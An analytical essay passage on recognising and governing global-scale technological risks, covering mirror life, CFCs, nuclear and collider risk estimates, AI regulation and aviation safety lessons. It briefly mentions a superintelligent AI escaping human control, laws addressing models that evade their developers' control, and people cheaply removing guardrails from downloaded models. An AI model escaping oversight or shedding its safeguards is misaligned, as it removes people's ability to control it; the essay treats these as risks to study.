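The most direct response to a dangerous technology is to make people harder to harm. Nielsen mentions, as a speculative idea, wearable devices that would detect airborne threats and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. He also suggests securing buildings against disease. Laboratory space designed to contain dangerous germs and property in San Francisco cost within a small multiple of each other, both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. He takes this as a sign that society could afford to protect its buildings if biological disasters became common or severe enough.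 But at that price, 200 square feet for each of 8 billion people would cost $1,600 trillion, more than ten times the world's yearly output, so any realistic version would have to be much simpler.

Markets won't supply enough of these defences by themselves. Airlines pay for safety because passengers notice crashes, and deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Companies have much less reason to prevent harms that appear decades later or affect strangers. Nielsen also warns that defences tend to need coordination across a whole society, so technology can create new threats faster than institutions can improve the defences.

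When an attack is very difficult to defend against, governments try to control something the attacker needs. For nuclear weapons, this is fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which a few governments control fairly well. Fissile material is the obstacle to making a bomb, rather than design or energy. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said in a book published in 1974 that he knew of a method so simple that he didn't want to describe it, and at least two people later produced plausible designs. The energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and experts don't believe that any terrorist or other private group has ever had one.

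Bostrom would create a similar bottleneck in biology. Governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This bottleneck would be weaker than the one for nuclear weapons, because it would depend more on rules and less on how hard the material is to make. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, he thinks researchers should speed up work on detecting disease outbreaks and avoid working on laser isotope separation, which could make fissile material easier to produce.

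Controlling a scarce input requires monitoring it. If people can make a destructive technology without scarce inputs, Bostrom thinks governments might have to monitor everyone. He describes an extreme version in which each person wears a tag that continuously records sound and video, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond. He also thinks the world would need much stronger global governance, because a single country that refused to take part could leave everybody exposed.

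Watching everyone works badly when plotters are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack, and a system classifies 99.9% of people correctly. It will flag about 8 million innocent people along with 999 plotters. If officials watch only 10,000 buyers of a scarce material, a system with the same accuracy will produce about ten false alarms.

Monitoring also gives the people who run it power over everyone else. A government that can find every bomb-maker could use the same surveillance to find every political opponent. If a world government with this ability became murderous, there might be nobody left to stop it, so monitoring could itself become a global-scale risk.

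Nielsen shares this worry and calls reliance on trusted authorities "a single point of failure". He proposes designing monitoring so that the people doing it learn only what they need to know. Companies could screen DNA orders while the orders remained encrypted, and nuclear inspectors could confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning how it worked. He calls the general aim "provably beneficial surveillance" and accepts that nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Encryption can limit what officials see, but somebody still has to decide what counts as dangerous and what happens to people who break the rules, and those decisions could be abused.

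### Mirror life

Societies can also agree not to build something. Mirror life is the clearest current example. Many molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one. Their proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned against creating mirror organisms in the journal *Science*. Several of them had previously considered this a long-term goal. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes their reasoning. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might have little effect on it. It could then spread widely and cause lethal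 infections in many species. Most existing antibiotics would probably do little to stop it.

Designers might try to contain a mirror bacterium by making it depend on an artificial nutrient, as Freitas and Merkle proposed for self-copying machines. The scientists didn't think this would be enough. One of them, the synthetic biologist John Glass, says in HuffPost Greece's *Mirror Life* that absolute biological containment doesn't exist. People can usually tolerate an occasional escape when natural enemies and immune systems limit the damage, but a single escaped mirror bacterium might multiply until it couldn't be eradicated. Somebody could also deliberately remove the containment, and anyone who built a contained mirror bacterium would already have solved most of the problems of building an uncontained one.

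The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support research aimed at creating them. They estimated that the ability to make a mirror organism was at least a decade away and would require large investments, so there was time to act.

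Official bodies have since taken similar positions. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium. Since July the US government has refused to fund attempts to make mirror organisms, which it now treats as a dangerous form of gain-of-function research. But no binding worldwide ban exists, and many of the restrictions don't apply to privately funded laboratories.

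Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, quotes Glass as saying that almost everyone agrees mirror life is dangerous, but notes that preventing it is proving harder than people might expect. One difficulty is deciding where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and some kidney patients already take a drug made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Scientists don't need a mirror organism to make such drugs, but some of the techniques they develop for these molecules would bring them closer to creating one. The Straits Times proposes increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets nearer to a self-replicating organism, instead of relying on a single red line.

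The evidence of danger is also indirect, because nobody can confirm how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one. The case for refusal is still strong, because people would lose little from a ban even if scientists had overestimated the danger. Mirror organisms offer hardly any known benefit beyond the scientific achievement of creating them. Governments would find it much harder to refuse a technology that seemed likely to cure common diseases or win wars.

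### When a safe standard can hold

Designers can reply that Nielsen's argument is strongest when almost anyone can build the unsafe version. Many dangerous technologies have only a few makers or need an input that governments can control. In those cases, a common safety standard may protect everybody.

The more makers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will follow the standard. If ten makers each have an independent 99% chance of following it, there is a 90% chance that all of them will. With 1,000 makers, the chance is about 0.004%. A standard that 99% of makers follow prevents most of the harm from a technology that harms only individuals, but a single violation may be enough to cause ruin if the technology is capable of it.

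Makers have their own reasons to adopt a safe design if it's cheaper or works better, as Drexler claimed for nanoscale factories that don't copy themselves. If it costs more, they need to expect a penalty for avoiding it. A firm that saves $10 million by breaking the rules and faces a $50 million fine gains on average if its chance of being caught is below 20%. Fines also can't deter somebody who wants to cause the disaster.

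Even a heavy penalty is useless if nobody can detect violations. Violations of the CFC ban were easier to detect because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of violations, but the escape of a single mirror bacterium might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

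| What people want to prevent | Who could do it | Cost of complying | Detecting violations | Has the standard held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making CFCs | Chemical manufacturers | Modest, because substitutes exist | Possible from air samples | Mostly |
| Making nuclear weapons | States with fissile material | High for states that want military power | Often possible, because production needs large facilities | Partly, since nine states have them |
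| Creating mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Low, because the known benefits are small | Difficult, because much of the work has legitimate uses | So far |
| Removing guardrails from downloaded AI models | Anyone with the skill and a few hundred dollars | High for users who want unrestricted answers | Very difficult | No |

These conditions can change. A new method of enriching uranium could let many more groups make fissile material, and equipment that only a national laboratory can afford today may become cheap. Mirror bacteria are the hardest item in the table to make, but once they exist they could be among the easiest to copy, because anybody with a living sample could grow more without knowing how to build them. An agreement not to create them therefore has to be in effect before anyone makes the first one.

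## Can global-scale risks be recognised in advance?

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could create them. Applying stricter rules to global-scale risks than to individual harms depends on people regularly recognising those risks in advance, because a rule that takes effect after the damage has begun is another way of correcting harm case by case. Their record of doing so is mixed.

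### Sixty years of chlorofluorocarbons

Thomas Midgley, a chemist whose team worked for the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, discovered the first CFCs in 1928, according to EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone*. The team wanted a refrigerant that would not poison people or catch fire, so it looked for compounds that evaporate easily and hardly react with anything. By the early 1970s manufacturers were making nearly a million tons of CFCs a year, according to Jacobsen's *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion*, a lesson plan for the American Chemical Society.

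CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they were unreactive, but this also made them dangerous in the atmosphere. A more reactive gas would have broken down near the ground, while CFCs lasted long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues, who wanted to use CFCs to trace the movement of air, reported that the atmosphere still contained nearly all of the CFCs ever made of the two main types. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* quotes their view that this posed "no conceivable hazard".

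A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a different answer. They calculated that ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere would split chlorine atoms off the CFCs. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to another oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way.

The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, but manufacturers argued that the evidence was inconclusive, and there was no obvious substitute for CFCs in refrigerators. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFC production at 1977 levels would eventually reduce the world's ozone by 5–7%, and the public lost interest. In 1985 British scientists, who had been measuring ozone from the ground in Antarctica for decades, reported that end-of-winter ozone there had fallen by 40%. Forecasters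 had identified the right chemicals but had missed the reactions on icy clouds that make the loss over Antarctica so severe. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC production, and they later agreed to end it.

The published warning therefore came 46 years after the first CFCs, and the treaty 13 years after that. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* describes models of what would have happened without the treaty. If atmospheric chlorine had kept growing by 3% a year, the ozone layer could have collapsed by the middle of this century. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought people had been lucky that industry used chlorine compounds, because bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently. If industry had used bromine compounds instead, he said in his Nobel lecture, there could have been an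 ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

Some people did see a threat to the ozone layer in advance. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that exhaust from a proposed fleet of 500 supersonic airliners could destroy much of the layer. Later estimates varied widely, but he raised the question before the fleet existed. The risk was easier to think of because the aircraft would have released their exhaust directly into the ozone layer, whereas nobody expected a refrigerator to affect it.

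Regulators could have suspected CFCs earlier, without knowing any ozone chemistry, by asking where a million tons a year of a gas that nothing destroys would end up. Linn Persson and colleagues (2013) proposed three conditions for a chemical to threaten the whole planet: it disrupts a vital Earth process in an unknown way, nobody discovers the disruption until it is global, and the disruption is hard to reverse. CFCs meet these conditions, according to *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*. Nobody can check in advance for an unknown effect, but chemists can measure how long a substance lasts and how far it travels. Lovelock knew both facts about CFCs in 1973 but did not see them as a hazard.

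Taleb's rule, under which a regulator checks whether damage in one place could spread through the whole system, might have failed for CFCs. A refrigerant leak in one kitchen doesn't cause a leak in the next, so a regulator in 1930 could reasonably have called the harm local. The rule works for CFCs only if the regulator also checks whether the substance itself spreads.

### Two calculations about bombs

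In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But the lithium-7 produced tritium, another fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. Nielsen estimates that the excess yield alone was about 600 times that of the Hiroshima explosion. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and people still dispute how many it killed.

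Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse in a chain reaction. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the analysis in a 1946 report. They correctly concluded that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out.

The 1946 report may have succeeded where the Castle Bravo estimate failed because its method left more room for error. Castle Bravo's designers made a best estimate of the yield by adding up the reactions they thought would matter, so one omission was enough to make it badly wrong. The three physicists who wrote the 1946 report checked whether a runaway reaction was possible even on generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses, so a mistake would have changed their answer only if it was larger than the whole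 safety margin. They still recommended further work, because they saw a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. Like humanity's survival so far, their success is only weak evidence that such calculations are reliable.

Nobody calculated the probability that the test would cause a catastrophe, but Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped it if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2002) reports that the physicist Hans Bethe, when Kent asked him about this, thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

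### A tiny probability times the world's population

Kent, a physicist, was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to switch on in 1999. A few people feared that smashing gold nuclei together might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. A strangelet that was stable enough and negatively charged could attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that such an object couldn't exist or that the collider couldn't make one.

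They also looked for a natural version of the experiment. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. If strangelets were dangerous, similar collisions in space would destroy stars, and astronomers don't see this happening often. Two groups calculated the largest chance of disaster consistent with these observations. The table shows their results for ten years of running, multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive.

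| Basis of the calculation | Chance of disaster is at most | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 50,000 | 120,000 |

The group that studied stars called 1 in 50 million "a safe and stringent upper bound" on the risk. Kent thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He concludes that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone, which has the same expected death toll, is at least as bad. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence doesn't refute this argument, because Kent uses the product only as a minimum for how bad the risk is. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate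 deaths should demand an even lower probability.

The same group said its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years, or 50 million runs of ten years each. If every run had a 1 in 50 million chance of disaster, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point during those runs would be 63%. The group that studied the Moon made a similar mistake. Its first draft described limits as weak as 1 in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and the group removed this description after Kent complained. Kent understood that the US government had already approved the experiment on the basis of the first draft.

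These figures are upper limits. The true chance could be zero, and Kent accepts that it is exactly zero if current theory is correct. His criticism shows that the observations alone weren't reassuring enough, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. The collider then ran for about 25 years without incident, but that would have been almost certain even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 50 million per decade.

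People disagree about how low the risk of a global catastrophe would need to be. Britain's radiation authority wanted the yearly risk from a nuclear waste site to be below one in a million, typically for accidents that would kill fewer than ten people. Kent adjusts this limit for the world's population and gets about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or 1 in 10²² if future generations are counted. Some officials preferred to compare the collider's risk with the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry couldn't excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

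His stricter limits are probably impossible to demonstrate because any safety argument might contain a mistake, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the real chance would be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of error adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure. A second argument helps a great deal if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. In the collider case, the two arguments shared some assumptions, because the comparison with the Moon also relied on theory. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest.

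### What helped people see the danger

| Case | Had anyone described the mechanism? | Comparison with nature | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Not until 1974 | None | University chemists, after four decades of use | Missed for 46 years |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Natural nitrogen oxides also destroy ozone | A university chemist | Raised in time |
| Castle Bravo | The designers dismissed it | None | The designers, in secret | Missed |
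| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | None used | Physicists on the project | Correctly ruled out |
| Strangelets | Yes | Cosmic rays striking the Moon | Two groups of physicists, then Kent | No disaster, but reviewers overstated the margin |

In these cases, people investigated the danger properly once somebody had described how it might happen. They missed it when nobody had thought of the mechanism or when they had dismissed it. Five well-known cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that the hardest step in recognising a risk is thinking of the right question to investigate.

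Comparing a technology with a natural process can put an upper limit on the risk even when people don't understand the mechanism, provided the two are similar enough. CFCs and mirror bacteria have no natural precedent, which is a reason to investigate their risks more closely.

Outsiders discovered the problem with CFCs, and Kent found a mistake in how physicists judged an acceptable risk, but the atmospheric calculation turned out well without outsiders. Still, people who want a project to go ahead may be poor judges of its safety. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

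Price holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. By Kent's arithmetic, that risk would still mean 800 expected deaths, so even this limit may be too high.

A low bar for flagging substances as dangerous produces many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 new substances come onto the market and two of them could damage the whole planet. A test that catches both but wrongly flags 3% of the others will produce about 300 false alarms. If each study costs $1 million, checking every flagged substance would cost about $300 million. Banning them all would take about 300 harmless products off the market. A low bar is therefore much easier to defend for investigating substances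 than for banning them.

### Harms that start small and add up

Manheim's warning that individually harmless technologies could together bring down civilisation has a counterpart for AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI might cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse. In the "decisive" version, the cause is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it cannot survive a shock it would once have withstood.

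Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where people can't tell fabricated evidence from real evidence, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government would struggle to organise a response to a cyberattack if nobody believed its announcements.

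A simple model shows how this could happen without any single harm getting worse. Suppose a society can repair 100 harms a year. It suffers 60 at first, and the number grows by 5% a year. It repairs everything until year 11, when it falls slightly behind. If every five unrepaired harms permanently reduce capacity by one from the next year, capacity falls by about a quarter by year 17 and reaches zero in year 21. Someone who looked at the harms separately would have classed each as an individual adverse impact.

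The distinction is still useful, but people have to re-sort harms as circumstances change and add them up across products. In the model, other people gradually lose the ability to help, so a harm that belongs in one category today can belong in the other twenty years later. Climate change shows why harms have to be added up, since the exhaust from a billion cars warms the planet even though each car contributes almost nothing.

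The model also implies that it would be useful to measure how much harm goes unrepaired and how much capacity remains. But its numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment that leaves open where the real thresholds are. The weakest step is the claim that people would never recover. Societies have rebuilt after wars, famines and plagues, so the argument needs a reason why they couldn't do so again. One possible reason, suggested by Manheim, is that people may lose the ability to return to simpler technology.

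The legal scholar Noam Kolt is concerned with harms from AI that nobody predicts. He calls them "black swans", Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. One of his examples is a farm-management system that causes large-scale crop failure. Because nobody can list such events in advance, he recommends that regulators adopt varied regulations that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, keep experimenting with new ones, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

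That is sensible advice for dangers nobody has thought of, but calling a disaster a black swan can make it seem less foreseeable than it was. Kolt counts COVID-19 as a black swan, but Taleb did not, because experts had warned about pandemics for years. Governments had recognised the risk but had not prepared for it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why better forecasting might not be enough. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

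In 1930 Frigidaire could easily have chosen a refrigerant other than CFCs, but nobody knew of a reason to. By 1974, when scientists warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, a worldwide industry had grown up around them. Governments first restricted CFCs in aerosol sprays, for which manufacturers had substitutes, and took much longer to restrict them in refrigerators. Even after production stopped, the CFCs already in the air kept destroying ozone, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to last until about the 2060s.

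Recognising a risk early doesn't ensure that it is controlled, but it can happen while the technology is still easy to stop. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the Earth, but countries still built their economies on fossil fuels. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before any company or patient depended on the technology, when stopping its development was about as easy as it would ever be.

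Collingridge didn't expect people to become much better at prediction. He advised them to choose technologies they can monitor and cheaply correct if the choice proves wrong. This is good advice for harms that accumulate, since a society that keeps production small early on has less to undo, but it doesn't help with a technology whose first failure would be catastrophic.

### Where current laws draw the line

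Lawmakers have begun to write the distinction into rules for AI. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to such models' "high-impact capabilities". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, society in general, fundamental rights, public security, or people's health and safety. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

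Hacker and colleagues take "specific" to mean that the risk must be markedly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. This reading leaves out small or old models that hospitals or power companies depend on. A model can also lose its classification when a better one appears, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. And because the definition mentions the market, lawyers could argue that it excludes harms with little economic effect.

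The definition is also very broad in one respect, because it covers violations of fundamental rights that courts could put right and doesn't require the damage to be irreversible. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which is closer to the idea of global-scale risk. The code concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it lists being hard to reverse as one sign of a systemic risk.

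California's SB 53 (2025) defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

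New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at the "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damages. Lawmakers later replaced this with "catastrophic risk", defined much as it is in California's law. The original wording didn't require a single incident, so it could have covered some harms that build up over time.

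| Test | Harms it would leave out |
|---|---|
| EU "systemic risk" | Harm from small or older models, and possibly harm with little effect on the market |
| California's "catastrophic risk" | Harm that builds up over many incidents, unforeseeable harm, and side effects of ordinary use |
| New York's "catastrophic risk", as amended | Much the same as California's |

California's measure of harm would misclassify both the Castle Bravo nuclear test and CFCs if it were used to identify global-scale risks. Castle Bravo would probably count as a catastrophe, because one explosion seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation, although the rest of the world could still help them. CFCs wouldn't count, because no single incident damaged the ozone layer.

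California's lawmakers had another purpose. An incident that kills 51 people gives investigators something definite to examine, and a low threshold may help them identify a dangerous system before it does more harm. But a developer could address every risk of killing 51 people in one incident without considering a slower danger to everyone. And the word "material", like More's "significant probability", could let people dismiss a very unlikely disaster, such as the one the hypothetical technology B might cause.

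Lawmakers expected some of these tests to go out of date. The European Commission can change the computing threshold as technology improves. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers. But the law doesn't require a yearly review of which harms count as catastrophic.

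## Do small accidents teach enough to prevent large ones?

California's threshold of about 50 deaths or serious injuries is most useful if investigators can learn enough from a limited disaster to prevent a much larger one. Commercial aviation provides the best evidence that they can.

### How flying became safer

MIT professor Arnold Barnett has calculated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight since 1968, including deaths from deliberate attacks. The table gives his figures from MIT News' *Study*.

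| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

By this measure, flying became about 39 times safer. Nielsen's estimate of roughly 50 times is higher, but it may be right by now. Cirium, an aviation data firm, puts the rate for 2020–2024 at one death per 27 million passengers, although its figures aren't directly comparable with Barnett's.

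Airline deaths vary too much from year to year for a single year to show a trend. MIT News reports that 12 people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, 394 people died on board in 2025, and two crashes accounted for 77% of those deaths.

Barnett doesn't claim to explain the improvement. Better engines and navigation would have saved lives even if nobody had studied a crash. But individual cases show how investigators made aircraft safer. In January 1954 a De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the weakened metal split.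 De Havilland strengthened the cabin, but investigators had found the fault only after the second crash.

Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. Investigators had about five non-fatal accidents to study for every fatal one, and many were minor, such as a tail striking the runway. Even the deadliest accident in aviation history, a 1977 collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife that killed 583 people, left the rest of the industry able to respond. Flight recorders preserve evidence that a crash would otherwise destroy. Because many aircraft share a design, one correction can protect thousands of them.

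People can also learn before anyone gets hurt. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) account of its own record, gives an example from 2017. An airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and voluntarily reported that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The FAA could then fix the problem before it misled another crew. The crew spoke freely because the agency doesn't usually punish honest mistakes.

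Even the aviation industry learns less from accidents than it could. IATA found that countries had completed the reports required by an international treaty for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure was 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025. Missing reports may contribute to that rate, but so may poorer airports and older aircraft.

### What a clean record can prove

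Suppose a system has run n times without an accident, and each run has the same chance p of causing one. The probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so people can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, for instance, the upper bound is about 1%.

People therefore need about 3 million trials without an accident to show that a rate is below one in a million. How long that takes depends on how many trials they get each year.

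| System | Trials per year | Time needed without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Airline flights | 38.7 million | 4 weeks |
| Nuclear reactors, counting each year of operation as a trial | 440 | 6,800 years |
| One system that covers the whole world, counted the same way | 1 | 3 million years |

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Over 6,800 years, engineers would replace every reactor many times, and each new design would need its own record.

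Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered programs that control aircraft, which may need a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, testers would have to run such a program for 3 billion hours without a failure to show that it met that rate. That is about 342,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. If they fixed a fault, they would have a new program and would have to start again.

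Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the correct versions could outvote a faulty one. This would work very well if the versions failed independently. But programmers often make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a program, and testers would need about as many hours to prove independence as to test the whole system directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if somebody starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only about even. Anyone who claims a failure rate of one in a billion per hour after a year of testing must have believed something close to that before the testing began. Careful development and mathematical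 proofs can increase confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these could increase it enough to support such a claim.

Airliners that depend on such software have flown very safely. Both papers show that nobody could have established this from tests beforehand, but neither shows that the software is dangerous.

Engineers can try to estimate the chance of a rare disaster from the more common failures that would lead to it. Suppose a disaster happens only if three barriers fail together, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. A few thousand tests can measure each barrier's failure rate. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in a million each time the barriers are needed. But if a power cut disables all three once in every 1,000 times, the risk is about 1,000 times higher. Engineers use this method to avoid running millions of trials, but they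 would need about 3 million to rule out a shared cause that disables all three barriers more than once in a million times.

Small accidents may also have different causes from large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, found that BP had wrongly taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Preventing injuries such as falls on the stairs does not show a company whether a tower full of petrol is about to overflow.

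### Warnings that people did not act on

Sometimes small failures do reveal the danger, and the people responsible go ahead anyway. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had not worked properly in the cold, and hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets as a result.

Engineers had found damaged O-rings after shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA and its contractor came to accept damage that the design was not supposed to allow, because the shuttle kept returning safely. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Each safe return made the next launch seem more reasonable, although by the rule of three, two dozen safe flights cannot rule out, with 95% confidence,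 a risk of disaster as high as about one in eight per flight.

The night before the launch, the contractor's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged this advice, and the contractor's managers overruled it. The people in that discussion looked for a link between temperature and seal damage only among the flights with damaged seals, where it was hard to see. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights. Seals were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest launches all being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The pattern is easier to find in hindsight, but the evidence was available before the launch.

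Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many disasters happen after somebody recognises the danger but pressure, incentives or poor communication prevent action. Investigators find this pattern in disasters that people often treat as freak accidents. For example, staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that rising interest rates could seriously damage the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen.

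The same thing has happened in aviation. In January 2025 a passenger jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, a plane had earlier come within 200 feet of a helicopter there and aborted its landing. A working group set up after that near miss recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did neither. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. Seven years earlier, the FAA had described its goal as finding and fixing safety problems before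 they could cause an accident.

Kroll and colleagues chose well-known disasters and relied on other researchers' accounts, so they can't show how often organisations ignore warnings. An investigator looking back from a disaster will find the warning that came true and may overlook many that didn't. Kroll and colleagues also say that accidents can happen when every part works as intended, and some of those accidents may have had no specific warning to ignore. They reject discussions of AI as an existential risk, which they think distract people from how real systems cause harm, so they might not extend their lessons to ruin.

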